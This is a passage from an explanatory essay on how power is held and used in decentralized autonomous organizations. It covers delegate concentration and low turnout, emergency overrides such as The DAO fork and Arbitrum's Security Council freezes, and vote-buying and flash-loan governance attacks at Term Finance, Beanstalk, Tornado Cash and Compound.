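| First | 260,000 | 260,000 |
| Second | 170,000 | 430,000 |
| Third | 90,000 | 520,000 |
| Fourth | 50,000 | 570,000 |
| Fifth | 30,000 | 600,000 |

The largest delegate falls short of the 400,000 quorum, but the top two together exceed it, so the coalition has two members. If the quorum were 250,000, the coalition would have one member. If it were 700,000, there would be no coalition, because the five delegates together couldn't reach it.

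"Coalition" here refers only to the delegates' combined votes and doesn't imply that they cooperate. The largest delegate can be a coalition of one and still be outvoted. With a quorum of 250,000, the other four could defeat the largest by 340,000 votes to 260,000, but only if they all voted. If they stayed away, the largest delegate could pass any proposal.

Madhwal and colleagues could calculate the coalition for 38 DAOs. In 24 of them (63 percent), the coalition needed only one delegate. The share was similar among DAOs that had held a vote in the past year (14 of 23), so inactive DAOs don't explain the result. The largest coalition had 18 members.

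In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was higher than the total of all delegated votes. With these added to the sample, one delegate could meet the quorum alone in 24 of 49 DAOs, or about half. In most of the 49, then, either a single delegate could meet the quorum or all the delegates combined could not.

### Who proposes, executes and vetoes

Voting is only one of the places where someone can control a DAO. Madhwal and colleagues distinguish six layers of authority:

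- agenda access, or who can bring a proposal to a vote;
- voting and delegation;
- decision thresholds, such as the quorum;
- execution constraints, such as timelocks;
- emergency authority to pause or cancel;
- external dependencies, such as oracles.

A DAO can be open in one layer and closed in another. For example, it might let anyone vote but let only a small committee choose the proposals. Madhwal and colleagues measured the voting and threshold layers across their sample and relied mainly on documents and individual cases to describe the others.

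For *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) read the contracts and documentation of the same 48 large DAOs. They found 19 in which only voters with a minimum amount of voting power can start a formal proposal, and 13 in which only approved people can. Most of the others combine the two routes. Only two let anyone propose. One of them is Maker, which issues a stablecoin, but its voting site displays only the proposals that its core team puts forward.

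Half of the 48 DAOs vote on the blockchain. In nearly all of these, anyone can call the contract that checks the result and carries it out. The other half vote on Snapshot, a website where voting is free. They usually depend on the signers of a multisignature wallet, typically well-known members, to carry out the decision. Two DAOs, CoW Swap and SuperRare, reduce this dependence by letting anyone vouch for a result with a deposit. If someone challenges the claim, token holders of a different protocol settle the dispute and the loser forfeits the deposit.

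In 38 of the 48 DAOs, someone can cancel a proposal after it is submitted. Among those that vote on the blockchain, 11 give a veto to a designated account, typically a multisignature wallet, and nine let proposers withdraw their own proposals. Aave, a lending protocol, has cancelled nine proposals that had already passed.

Madhwal and colleagues' sample leaves out DAOs that vote only on Snapshot, where the signers may matter more than the largest delegate. Insiders can also have power through their own votes. *Slaying the Dragon* cites a study of 872 DAOs which found that in 7.5 percent of them, owners, administrators, developers and other contributors had, on average, enough votes to decide alone. Most core teams therefore can't rely on their own votes, so any that control a DAO must do so partly by drafting proposals, persuading large delegates or holding keys.

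### Why so few people vote

In the median DAO in Madhwal and colleagues' sample, the votes cast on recent proposals came to 4.3 percent of all tokens. The number of accounts voting was about 3 percent of the number of registered delegates. Turnout was low in earlier years too. Falk, Pathan and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Governance*, collected some 450 votes held up to December 2022 at Aave, Compound, Uniswap and Lido, a service that lets people earn interest on Ethereum's currency. Average turnout ranged from 3.2 percent of tokens at Aave to 7.7 percent at Compound. A typical Lido vote had six or seven voters.

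Part of the explanation is that most tokens aren't set up for voting. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, 36 require holders to register their tokens before voting, and on average holders had registered only 21 percent of the tokens in circulation. Exchanges and lending protocols hold many of the rest, and they usually don't pass votes on to their customers. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, they held more tokens than all the registered voters combined. Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, but withdrew after a public outcry and called the registration a mistake.

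Voting also takes money and attention. Each vote on Ethereum is a transaction with a fee, which burdens small holders most. Suppose a DAO with ten million tokens considers paying $180,000 for a security check. Even if the money were entirely wasted, the loss would be 1.8 cents per token. A member with 100 tokens has $1.80 at stake, so a $2 fee would be more than they could save by voting, even if their vote were certain to decide the outcome. A member with a million tokens has $18,000 at stake and pays a similar fee.

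The small holder's vote almost never decides the outcome, either. Falk and colleagues found that nearly all proposals passed by a wide margin. There are also many proposals to vote on. Data that Messias and Ide (2025) compiled for *Fairness in Token Delegation* show 743 formal proposals at Aave alone by June 2025, or around three a week since its first votes in late 2020.

Uniswap's records suggest that fees affect who votes. Uniswap holds a free poll on Snapshot before a binding vote on the blockchain, which carries a fee. Pahari and colleagues found that more accounts take part in the polls, but the binding votes attract far more voting power, probably because large holders can afford the fee and see little point in a non-binding poll. Making votes free may therefore bring in more people without changing who decides.

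Some members don't vote because they have delegated their votes, which can be sensible. Others give up their votes for income. Curve, an exchange run by a DAO, pays a share of its revenue to people who lock up their tokens for as long as four years. Convex, a separate service, locks tokens on holders' behalf and gives them a tradable substitute, but keeps the votes. Pahari and colleagues found that Convex controlled 53 percent of Curve's voting power, and that similar services had majorities in two other DAOs. The lock was supposed to reserve influence for people with a long-term interest in the project, but many holders preferred to keep their money available.

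### Shareholders and representatives

The available figures show much lower turnout in DAOs than among company shareholders, so they don't support the defense that shareholders are passive too. *Slaying the Dragon* reports an average of 6.3 percent for DAOs and 70 to 80 percent for corporations, and Fritsch and colleagues cite about 70 percent turnout among shareholders of US companies. Large funds may account for much of the corporate figure and hide many small investors who never vote, but DAO turnout also counts large holders' votes in full and is still much lower.

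Some of the gap comes from how people count turnout. DAO turnout is often a share of all tokens, including those in the treasury or promised to staff, which normally shouldn't be voted. In the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, the median share of tokens held by outsiders was 79 percent. Counting only that share would raise Madhwal and colleagues' 4.3 percent turnout to only about 5.4 percent. Shareholders' better voting arrangements explain more of the gap, since people who own shares through a broker can usually still vote them.

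The comparison with companies works better for the concentration of voting power. Fritsch and colleagues compare Uniswap and Compound to shareholder meetings where a few large investors represent their own interests. If that is acceptable in a company, it is hard to see why it should be scandalous in a DAO. But a large holder who wins a DAO vote can sometimes move money within days, without going through a board.

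A second defence is that delegation is a form of representation. It saves members time, delegates vote in public, and members can usually withdraw their support at any time. Delegation also isn't the main cause of concentration. Pahari and colleagues compared the combined share of votes held by the top ten delegates with that of the top ten direct voters, and found almost no difference in about 40 percent of the DAOs that allow delegation. In a fifth of the DAOs they studied, the delegates' share was more than five percentage points higher, and at Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the gap was 19.5 points. The 0x Protocol, which lets a holder divide votes among several delegates, was an exception because its delegated votes were less concentrated than its direct votes.

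Whether delegates represent their supporters well is harder to measure. Messias and Ide used language models to infer members' priorities from posts on 14 DAO forums, compared these with delegates' past behaviour, and report frequent mismatches. They also blame websites such as Tally for ranking delegates by voting power, which sends more votes to those who already have the most. A member who simply picks the first name on the list has made little effort to find a delegate who shares their priorities. The evidence about members' priorities is thin because the typical forum user had posted only once or twice, and people who post may want different things from those who don't.

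### Power held and power used

The older studies looked more closely at how large voters used their power. For each proposal, Falk and colleagues found the smallest group of voters who together cast at least half of the votes. At all four platforms, the top three or four voters could have decided almost every proposal by agreeing. Gauntlet, a firm that models financial risk and had Compound as a client, was in the smallest group on 66 of about 140 Compound proposals.

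Fritsch and colleagues distinguished between delegates' potential and exercised power. A delegate has potential power over a vote if switching sides would have changed the result, and exercised power if the result would have been different without their votes. At Compound, one delegate could have changed the outcome of five of the nine proposals on which they voted. Large delegates' exercised power was far smaller than their potential power. As a group, they took a different side from the small delegates on only 6 of 84 proposals at Compound and 1 of 10 at Uniswap. Uniswap's second-largest delegate, with votes worth over $13 million, had never voted.

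This is good evidence that large holders don't routinely force decisions on an unwilling majority, but weaker evidence that they have little influence. Small delegates may follow large ones, and the forum debates and polls before a formal vote tend to remove contested proposals. If someone drops an idea at that stage because a large delegate objects, that influence won't appear in the voting record.

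Open conflicts do occur, and the largest investors don't always win. The venture capital firm a16z had lent more than half of its votes at Uniswap and Compound to university clubs, start-ups and charities. In February 2023, Uniswap's members voted on whether to expand to another blockchain using a messaging service called Wormhole. Falk and colleagues recount that a16z had invested in a competing service and voted against the proposal. Several of its delegates, mostly university clubs, voted in favour, and the proposal passed. The firm had promised to leave its delegates' votes in place for at least six months, even if the delegates opposed it every time.

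## Founders, key holders and emergency councils who can override the code

Override power is the ability of identifiable people to change what a DAO's code would otherwise do. Voting records don't show overrides made outside the vote. In several DAO crises, a small group changed a result that the code had already produced or was about to produce. The first major override came within months of the launch of The DAO.

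### The DAO and the fork of 2016

The German start-up Slock.it launched The DAO on Ethereum at the end of April 2016 as an investment fund without managers. People bought its tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and were to vote on which projects to finance. A group of "curators" checked that proposals were legal and authentic but did not choose between them. The sale raised about $150 million in four weeks. No investor held as much as 4 percent of the tokens, and the hundred largest together held less than half, so ownership was far less concentrated than in most DAOs today. Under the fund's terms, the code prevailed over any description that disagreed with it.

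Members could leave by "splitting", which moved their share of the ether into a new "child DAO". The contract had a flaw: it paid members before updating their balances. On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be a program that runs as soon as the money arrives. Suppose a member with 100 ether in the fund asks to leave. The contract checks the balance and pays 100 ether. Before the contract sets the balance to zero, the recipient's program requests the withdrawal again. The balance is still 100, so the contract pays a second time. Thirty rounds would yield 3,000 ether.

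On 17 June 2016, someone began using this flaw and took about 3.6 million ether, worth some $60 million. The members couldn't vote fast enough to stop it. But the rules delayed the attacker too, because nobody could withdraw ether from a new child DAO for several weeks. Volunteers used the time to exploit the same flaw and move most of the remaining ether out of other attackers' reach.

Ethereum's developers and users debated what to do about the stolen ether. They could do nothing and let the attacker keep it. They could adopt a "soft fork", in which the operators of Ethereum's computers would ignore any transaction that moved the money, freezing the ether without returning it. Developers wrote the software for this but dropped the plan when researchers showed that an attacker could use it to overload the network at almost no cost. The remaining option was a "hard fork", a change to the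 ledger's rules that older software doesn't accept. It would move the fund's ether, including the stolen part, to a contract from which investors could reclaim their money.

An informal poll asked holders of ether, rather than members of The DAO, whether to go ahead with the fork, and weighted their votes by how much ether they held. Holders of only 5.5 percent of all ether voted. Votes in favour made up 87 percent of the total, or less than 5 percent of all ether, and a quarter of them came from a single account. The poll wasn't binding. The operators decided the matter by choosing which software to run, and the developers of the most popular program had made the fork its default setting. Most operators adopted the fork on 20 July.

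A minority kept running the old software. On their version of the ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, the theft was never reversed. Anyone who owned ether before the split ended up with coins on both ledgers.

Those who refused the fork argued that the ledger was valuable because nobody could undo a valid entry, and that the fork broke that promise. The investors had accepted terms under which the code prevailed, and the code had allowed every withdrawal. Someone claiming to be the attacker made the same argument in an open letter and described the ether as a reward for using a feature of the contract. The writer has never been identified. A person could think the attacker was a thief and still worry about the precedent. Many supporters of the fork had a conflict of interest because they stood to get their own money back. And if a majority could reverse this transfer, the safety of everyone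 else's money would depend on the majority's goodwill. Operators could also no longer tell a government that reversing a transaction was impossible.

Supporters answered that Ethereum was less than a year old and, as Buterin argued, still in development. They also thought a contract's code is an attempt to express what people have agreed, and no investor had agreed to give the fund away. Opponents were free to keep the old ledger and did so, but most businesses and users adopted the new one.

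Reversals have not become routine on Ethereum, despite fears that they would. In November 2017, a user accidentally disabled a contract that many wallets made by the company Parity depended on, locking up about 514,000 ether. Holders voted on a rescue in April 2018, but 55 percent of the votes were against it, and the ether remained locked.

### Arbitrum's Security Council and the KelpDAO theft

Arbitrum's DAO has a standing Security Council of twelve people, and token holders elect half of them every six months. Any nine members can change the network's core contracts immediately, without a vote or timelock. The DAO's constitution reserves this power for security emergencies and requires the council to publish an explanation afterwards.

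In April 2026, the council used this power to take money out of a thief's account. The victim was KelpDAO, which issues rsETH, a token that represents ether deposited by its customers. On 18 April, hackers obtained 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, through the bridge that carries the token between blockchains, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). They used rsETH to take real ether from Aave, which seriously affected the lending market. LayerZero, which supplied the bridge's technology, attributed the theft to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. About 30,766 ether, worth $71 million, ended up in an account on Arbitrum.

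Moving ether normally requires the account's private key, a secret number that only the owner should have. The council got around this by changing how Arbitrum identifies a sender. People can send instructions to Arbitrum through an "inbox" contract on Ethereum, which passes on each instruction with the sender's address. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council replaced this contract with a version that let the council name another address as the sender. It then sent an instruction in the thief's name, which transferred the ether to an address that only Arbitrum's governance can move money from, and restored the original inbox. These steps formed a single Ethereum transaction, so either all of them took effect or none did.

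The council acted at 11:26 p.m. New York time on 20 April (3:26 a.m. UTC on 21 April). Its forum post gives the New York hour but dates it 21 April, which can't be right because The Block published its report at 12:26 a.m. New York time that day. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* also cites Arbitrum's announcement, which has the correct date.

The council froze the funds more than two days after the theft, though one reply to its post praised it for acting "within hours". Another commenter suggested that a delay of days would be a reason to reconsider either the number of signatures or the monitoring. Some of the delay may have been worthwhile. Law enforcement had given the council information about the thief's identity, and Arbitrum said it had done considerable technical checking before it acted. The council was lucky that the thief had left the ether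 where it was. After the freeze, according to The Defiant, the thief moved another $1.5 million from Ethereum to Bitcoin.

### Who gets the frozen money

Nine people could freeze the ether, but releasing it required a vote of the DAO. Aave Labs (the developer of Aave), KelpDAO and three other organizations proposed sending the ether to a recovery effort for holders of rsETH. The original proposal, which Goverland (2026) reproduces, named as the recipient a multisignature wallet whose four signers came from Aave Labs, KelpDAO and two other firms. Three of the four would have to approve each payment. In a non-binding first vote, 90.96 percent supported the release, as The Block reported in *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026).

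By then, families with unpaid court judgments against North Korea, totalling more than $877 million, had claimed the ether as North Korean property. On 1 May, according to Unchained, they obtained a New York court order that barred the DAO from moving it. Their lawyer, Charlie Gerstein, notified the DAO by posting the order on its forum. The families had little hope of getting the ether until the council took control of it and gave them someone to pursue, because a hacker who held the only key could ignore a court order.

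The order also led one delegate to abstain from the first vote because of the legal risk. The court later allowed a transfer to a wallet of Aave LLC, which agreed to obey the restraining notice, and stated that voting on the transfer or carrying it out would not violate the notice. Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, amended the proposal to match. The binding vote was due to end on 28 May, more than five weeks after the freeze.

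L2BEAT, a group that monitors networks built on Ethereum, voted in favour. In the forum thread, *[Constitutional] AIP*, it argued that the court had not forced the DAO's decision and that the members had chosen the most responsible course available. This is true in the narrow sense that they could have rejected the transfer, but the court had decided which transfers they could approve without legal risk. Another supporter called the amended plan the most viable one given the restraining notice.

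In the same thread, a delegate checked the software's instruction and found that it would transfer 0.05 ether less than the full 30,765.67 ether promised in the text. The difference was about a hundred dollars in a transfer worth some $65 million. Another participant worked out that it would pay the transaction fee, which had to come from the frozen account. The delegate still objected that a court might not accept the explanation.

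### The second freeze

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.43 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Arbitrum's council froze part of it within a day, using the same method as in April. Nine of the council's twelve members again had to sign. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) puts the frozen amount at 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's governance token. Together they were worth about $30 million.

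This was the council's second seizure of funds that year, but the council had also used its emergency power for other purposes. *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동* (채, 2026) reported that on 2 October the council blocked the activation of new contracts written for Stylus, one of Arbitrum's programming systems, because of fears of attacks using AI. Existing Stylus contracts kept working.

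Private companies froze far more of the Binance money than the council did. Tether and Circle issue stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed price in dollars, and can block the tokens held at any address. They began freezing the stolen tokens within an hour, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). The two companies and the council together froze about 44 percent of the stolen money, or some $2.8 billion, of which the council froze about 1 percent. Tether and Circle didn't need a vote of token holders or the signatures of an elected council. If a DAO keeps its treasury in their stablecoins, a company that its members don't govern can therefore freeze that treasury, however well the DAO has limited the powers of its own officers.

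On 5 November, Binance asked the DAO to return the money. It expected the process to take about 49 days, according to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). Three Binance companies promised to cover, without limit, legal claims against the Arbitrum Foundation, the council's members and Offchain Labs, which developed Arbitrum. The offer was sensible, given the lawsuit over the KelpDAO money.

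By 2 December, members had cast 160.6 million votes in favour, above the quorum of 150 million, as CoinLab reported in *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close on 4 December. Approval would start a further delay of at least 18 days, so the money could not move before 22 December, and then only if there was no court order against the transfer.

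A thief could have used the frozen ARB to influence the DAO's votes rather than selling it. The 74.6 million tokens carry almost half the votes needed for the quorum of 150 million, which is only 1.5 percent of the ten billion tokens Arbitrum created at its launch.

### Founders who moved before the members did

Arbitrum's council used powers that members had already accepted. In other cases, founders sought approval only after a crisis had begun or after they had spent the money.

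Solend was a lending protocol on Solana, a competitor of Ethereum. In June 2022, one user had borrowed about $108 million against 5.7 million SOL, Solana's currency, which was about 95 percent of all the SOL deposited in the pool. The price of SOL was falling, and if it reached $22.30, the contract would let others sell up to a fifth of the position on the open market. Solend's developers feared that such a large sale would crash the price and leave lenders with losses. They tried to reach the user but got no answer.

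On 19 June, the developers proposed that the DAO give them temporary control of the account so that they could sell the SOL privately. The user hadn't stolen anything or broken any rule, but the developers expected the protocol's normal rules to do damage. The vote lasted only a few hours and passed with more than 97 percent in favour. One account cast about a million of the nearly 1.2 million votes. After a public outcry, a second vote the next day cancelled the first and extended the voting period to at least a day. The user then moved part of the debt elsewhere, and the developers never took over the account.

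The developers had a real problem, because the contract's rules were about to trigger a sale that the market could not absorb. But they were in effect asking one holder for permission to seize another's property, and a vote gives little protection when one account can decide it. The reversal depended on publicity, not on the voting rules.

Before the DAO launched in March 2023, Arbitrum co-founder Steven Goldfeder told Fortune (2023) that its token was "a tool to give governance power over to users". In their first major vote, users considered a package of founding rules that included 750 million ARB, then worth close to a billion dollars, for the Arbitrum Foundation. During the vote, it emerged that the foundation had already lent 40 million of those tokens to a trading firm and sold another 10 million for ordinary currency. A foundation representative said the vote was meant to ratify decisions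 already made.

More than 70 percent of the votes went against the package. The foundation apologized for its poor communication, split the package into separate proposals, published a budget and agreed to have the remaining 700 million tokens released gradually over four years. Members approved this and rejected a separate proposal to make the foundation return the 700 million. The foundation had a fair point that somebody must spend money to set up an organization before its members can vote. But it could have disclosed the spending before asking for votes. By refusing the package, members won better terms for the future, but the 50 million tokens were already gone.

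Founders can also keep control of valuable assets outside the blockchain. In December 2025, a delegate at Aave noticed that fees from currency swaps on the protocol's main website were going to the company Aave Labs instead of the DAO's treasury. The company replied that it had built and paid for the website, while the DAO governed the protocol. Ernesto Boado, a former technology chief at Aave, proposed that the DAO take ownership of the brand and web addresses. Aave Labs put the proposal to a vote, although Boado objected that the discussion wasn't finished. It failed, with about 55 percent against and most of the rest abstaining. In February 2026, the company offered to give the DAO all revenue from Aave-branded products in return for funding. The smart contracts could not settle the dispute because they didn't own the website or receive its fees.

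### Whether emergency power makes autonomy nominal

Critics of Arbitrum's council argue that a network on which nine people can move anyone's money is autonomous only in name. The cryptocurrency commentator Duo Nine, quoted in The Defiant, said of the April freeze that "with good justification any assets on Arbitrum can be taken from your wallet". *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) similarly concludes from the October freeze that the power to change the network's code remains highly concentrated. Robby Greenfield, who supported the April freeze in a forum reply, pointed out that the council could technically have named any address as the sender, not just a thief's.

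The council's defenders reply that its elected members openly used a known power to help victims of a crime. The security researcher known as samczsun hoped the industry would learn to protect users rather than be a source of free money for hackers. One forum commenter called the arrangement a middle path between a DAO with no emergency procedure and developers who hold the keys and answer to nobody. Councils have also vetoed hostile proposals, a use of their power that even people who dislike seizures may welcome.

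Each part of this defence has some merit but is weaker than it first appears. Token holders elect the council and can vote members out, but if a few large delegates dominate the vote, as they do in the typical DAO, winning an election doesn't show broad support. The election still gives the council more legitimacy than Solend's developers had, because token holders chose who would act before they knew whose money would be at stake.

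Most of the limits on the council concern who must agree to an action rather than what the action may be. Arbitrum's constitution gives a critical vulnerability in one of the DAO's own networks as an example of a security emergency. The action of 2 October, which closed a possible route of attack on the network, is close to that example. The two freezes fit it less well, because KelpDAO lost its money through a bridge and Binance lost its money from its own wallets. The council interpreted "emergency" broadly in both cases, and nobody outside it could object before the money moved. Several people who welcomed the April freeze therefore asked for a written policy on when the council may act, who may request it and how soon a vote must follow. Greenfield also wanted the DAO to set milestones after which the council would lose the power.

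Requiring a vote before release limits the council, because it can't keep the money or choose who gets it. The requirement gives less protection to someone whose account the council freezes by mistake. That person would have to persuade the council to act again or the DAO to pass a proposal, which Binance estimates takes about seven weeks. The council can take the money with nine signatures, but a vote to return it needs at least 150 million tokens, which an innocent owner with few friends among the large delegates might find hard to gather.

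The council reported both freezes publicly, whereas the 2021 rescue of the stablecoin TerraUSD was secret. Its reports matter because the change to the inbox is easy to miss. Basis Desk points out that the contract was back to normal by the end of the transaction, so anyone who checked it afterwards in the usual way would have seen no sign of the change. Ethereum's event log keeps a permanent trace that a specialist can find, but most users have to rely on such a specialist or on the council's own account.

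A stronger argument for emergency councils comes from The DAO, which didn't have one. People still overrode the outcome, but because no one had been given the power to do so, the response took more than a month, changed the ledger for every user of Ethereum, and relied on a poll with a turnout of 5.5 percent. The developers who wrote the fork had more influence than anyone else, but no one had elected them or defined their powers. If people will step in anyway when enough money is at stake, it is better to decide beforehand who they will be and what they must disclose.

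An easier override is likely to be used more often. The 2016 fork was so disruptive that Ethereum's users refused to repeat anything like it for the owners of the Parity wallets. Arbitrum's council needed only nine signatures and froze funds twice in just over six months. Now that the council has shown it can recover stolen money, victims of smaller thefts can reasonably ask why it helped KelpDAO and Binance but not them. A government can also ask it to freeze an account for reasons that many users would reject. Without a published policy, the council will have to decide each request under pressure from whoever is making it.

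The critics are therefore right about who ultimately controls the money on Arbitrum, but calling the network's autonomy "nominal" goes too far. Software handles ordinary transactions without the council's approval, and the two freezes affected the accounts of suspected thieves. That autonomy still depends on nine people choosing not to override it.

A DAO could keep much of the benefit with a narrower power. In April, the council needed only to stop the thief from spending the ether until the members could decide what to do with it. It could have done that with a tool that blocks withdrawals from one account for a fixed period and expires unless the DAO votes to extend the block. The block would have to last longer than the seven weeks a vote can take, which is a long wait for an innocent owner, but that owner would get the money back without having to win a vote.

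## Takeovers and rule changes by vote

A takeover works through a DAO's voting rules, unlike an override by founders or a council. Someone gathers enough votes to pass a proposal that the DAO hand over its money or its controls. If the vote count and quorum meet the requirements, the software carries out the decision, so members can lose everything without anyone breaking a rule.

### What control costs

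An attack pays when the money that a vote can reach exceeds the cost of winning the vote. That cost is usually less than the price of the tokens, because the attacker can sell them afterwards. If an attacker buys N tokens at an average price of P, later sells them for Q each and pays F in fees, a proposal that releases R makes a profit of

R − N(P − Q) − F.

Suppose that the DAO from which Ana wanted $180,000 counts only votes in favour towards its quorum of 400,000, that its tokens cost $2 each, and that its treasury holds $3 million in stablecoins. If opponents cast fewer than 400,000 votes, an attacker needs 400,000 tokens, which cost $800,000. If the token price halves after the attack, the attacker gets $400,000 back by selling them and makes $2.6 million overall before fees. If opponents cast 1.2 million votes instead, the net cost would triple to $1.2 million, and the attacker would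 still make $1.8 million before fees.

*SoK*, the survey of attacks by Feichtinger and colleagues, suggests leaving a DAO's own token out of R, since its price is likely to collapse after a theft. In March 2024, the treasury of Ampleforth, one of the 26 DAOs in the survey's data, was worth about five times as much as all the delegated votes, even without Ampleforth's own token. An attacker might still have struggled to buy enough votes, because the tokens on sale at Uniswap came to less than 9 percent of the delegated votes and large purchases push up the price. Other exchanges may have had more tokens for sale.

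A vote can also put money outside the treasury at risk. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026) reports that a last-minute vote in October 2026 gave an attacker control of Hifi, a lending protocol, and that about $1 million of users' collateral then moved. The report relies on one researcher, who goes by Spreek. If it is right, comparing the treasury with the price of votes would have missed the danger, because the attacker took borrowers' collateral and Hifi had almost no treasury in the 2024 data.

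### Term Finance

Term Finance, a lending protocol on Ethereum, set up a separate DAO for each of its vaults, the pools in which it invested depositors' money. On 23 August 2026, an attacker who had won votes in six of these DAOs removed about $8.5 million, or 68 percent of all the money in the vaults, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026).

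Depositors got votes only if they converted their vault shares into a governance token, and almost none had done so. In the vault that held ether, only 0.535 votes existed, each representing roughly one ether of deposits. *~$10.26M Lost* (2026), an analysis by the security firm BlockSec, found that the attacker spent 0.5 ether and received 0.485 votes, about 91 percent of the total.

Sources differ on what this cost in dollars. At The Block's valuation of the stolen ether, 0.5 ether was worth about $1,200, while Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026) gives $951. It is also unclear whether either figure covers the five smaller vaults, which held a dollar stablecoin. But according to Rekt's anonymous analysis, *Term Labs*, the attacker's two accounts appear to have started with about one ether each. Even if the attacker spent all of that,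 some $4,900, the attack returned more than 1,700 times as much.

The quorum was 5 percent of the governance tokens rather than of the deposits, so about $65 worth of deposits was enough to meet it in the ether vault. A quorum of 5 percent of the vault's deposits would have required about $345,000. An attacker with that much money could still have profited, but might have attracted attention.

Term's documentation described two safeguards: a seven-day delay before governance actions took effect and a right for depositors to veto them by vote. The veto was useless because depositors could vote only if they had converted their shares, and the attacker held nearly all the votes that existed.

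The delay failed for other reasons. The DAO could change its own delay, and according to Rekt the attacker's proposal switched it off before moving the money. Voting lasted just over six days, which gave depositors some warning, but the proposal looked like one of the vault managers' routine notices. BlockSec adds that nobody could cancel a proposal that had passed, so an intact delay would only have postponed the loss. Term has since closed the vaults to new deposits and revoked their DAOs' powers. When these analyses appeared, Term had not publicly explained why the safeguards failed, so the explanation comes from outsiders who read the blockchain.

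Control was also cheap at projects other than Term. At Moonwell, another lending protocol, votes costing roughly $1,800 put $1.08 million at risk in March 2026, according to The Block. In September, an attacker spent about $20,200 on votes at Neutron, a blockchain that had gone into long-term maintenance. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that the vote gave the attacker control of two applications holding $9.5 million. The proposal was titled "AI Agent Takeover", but there is no sign that an AI agent took part.

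The companies running Neutron's computers stopped the network, and those running Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain, stopped theirs too. Toon (2026), in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, estimates that the attacker got away with only about 20 percent of the money, which was still about 90 times the price of the votes. Stopping the attacker also shut down Cosmos Hub for a day for users who had nothing to do with Neutron.

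### Borrowed votes and a disguised proposal

An attacker who borrows tokens doesn't lose money when their price falls. The extreme case is a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. The lender asks for no collateral, because if the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction is reversed, including the loan. In the sum above, P − Q disappears and only the fees remain.

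On 17 April 2022, an attacker used a flash loan of about $1 billion to obtain two thirds of the votes at Beanstalk, which issued a stablecoin. An emergency rule let anyone with that share of the votes carry out a proposal immediately, even if they held the votes for only a few seconds. The proposal's text described a donation to Ukraine, but its code took the protocol's assets. *SoK* puts the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. Many DAOs now count only votes that people held before voting opened, which prevents attackers from using flash loans in this way.

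In May 2023, an attacker deceived the members of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, by submitting a proposal that closely resembled one they had already accepted. The members approved it, but it contained a feature that let the attacker replace the code after the vote. The new code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, against roughly 700,000 held by everyone else, and let them withdraw members' governance tokens. Within a week, the attacker proposed restoring the old arrangement, and that proposal also passed.

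The members of Tornado Cash did vote, so higher turnout would not have prevented the takeover. They needed someone to check that the code did what the text described, and to check again just before it ran. Such checks are rarer than one might expect. According to *SoK*, security audits of DAOs focus on programming errors and generally ignore the human and economic side of governance.

### Compound: an attack or a majority?

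People disagreed over whether a 2024 vote at Compound, a lending protocol, was an attack. A trader known as Humpy led a group called the Golden Boys, which wanted the DAO to place 499,000 of its COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, in an investment product the group had created. Members rejected the idea twice. A third version, Proposal 289, passed on 28 July 2024 with 51.84 percent of the votes, Haig reports in *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack*.

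Pahari and colleagues reconstructed the vote and found that 29 accounts had collected more than 680,000 tokens in the previous four months, about twice what forum members had suspected. Opposition had shrunk with each attempt, probably because members expected the third to fail like the first two. In the last 34 minutes, 82 percent of the votes in favour arrived, and the proposal won by fewer than 50,000 votes out of 1.3 million.

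At about $48 a token, the winning votes were worth about $33 million, more than the $24 million at stake. They cost the group far less than that, because it had borrowed 118,000 of the tokens and could keep or sell the rest. A defender who compared only the two totals would have wrongly concluded that the DAO was safe. The group may also have wanted more than the money, since some people estimated that the extra tokens would have let Humpy influence later votes, according to Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product*.

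The Golden Boys could argue that they had bought votes on the open market, as the rules allowed, and won. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* reported that Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, considered it a governance attack if they persisted against the will of all the other delegates. Lewellen's test is too broad if it means that a majority holder may never overrule the rest, since one vote per token permits exactly that. The timing is a better reason to doubt the result, because the group voted at the last minute and left opponents who would have voted no time to do so.

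The two sides settled, with Humpy agreeing to cancel the proposal and the DAO agreeing to create a product that would pay 30 percent of the protocol's reserves each year to people who lock up their COMP. The DAO would control this product, which met the main objection to the original plan, according to CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024). Delegates had drafted two defensive measures after the vote, but neither would have stopped Proposal 289. The DAO later appointed someone with the power to veto proposals.

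### How often a trusted party made the difference

*SoK* collects 28 incidents at DAOs up to 2024. Pahari and colleagues class 16 of them as governance attacks, meaning that a different voting system would have prevented them. Six of the 16 exploited bugs in the governance code, and in the other ten the attackers acquired tokens to vote with. Five of those ten attacks failed, all at DAOs where a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. Someone also had a veto at Yuan Finance but did not use it, and the attack succeeded.

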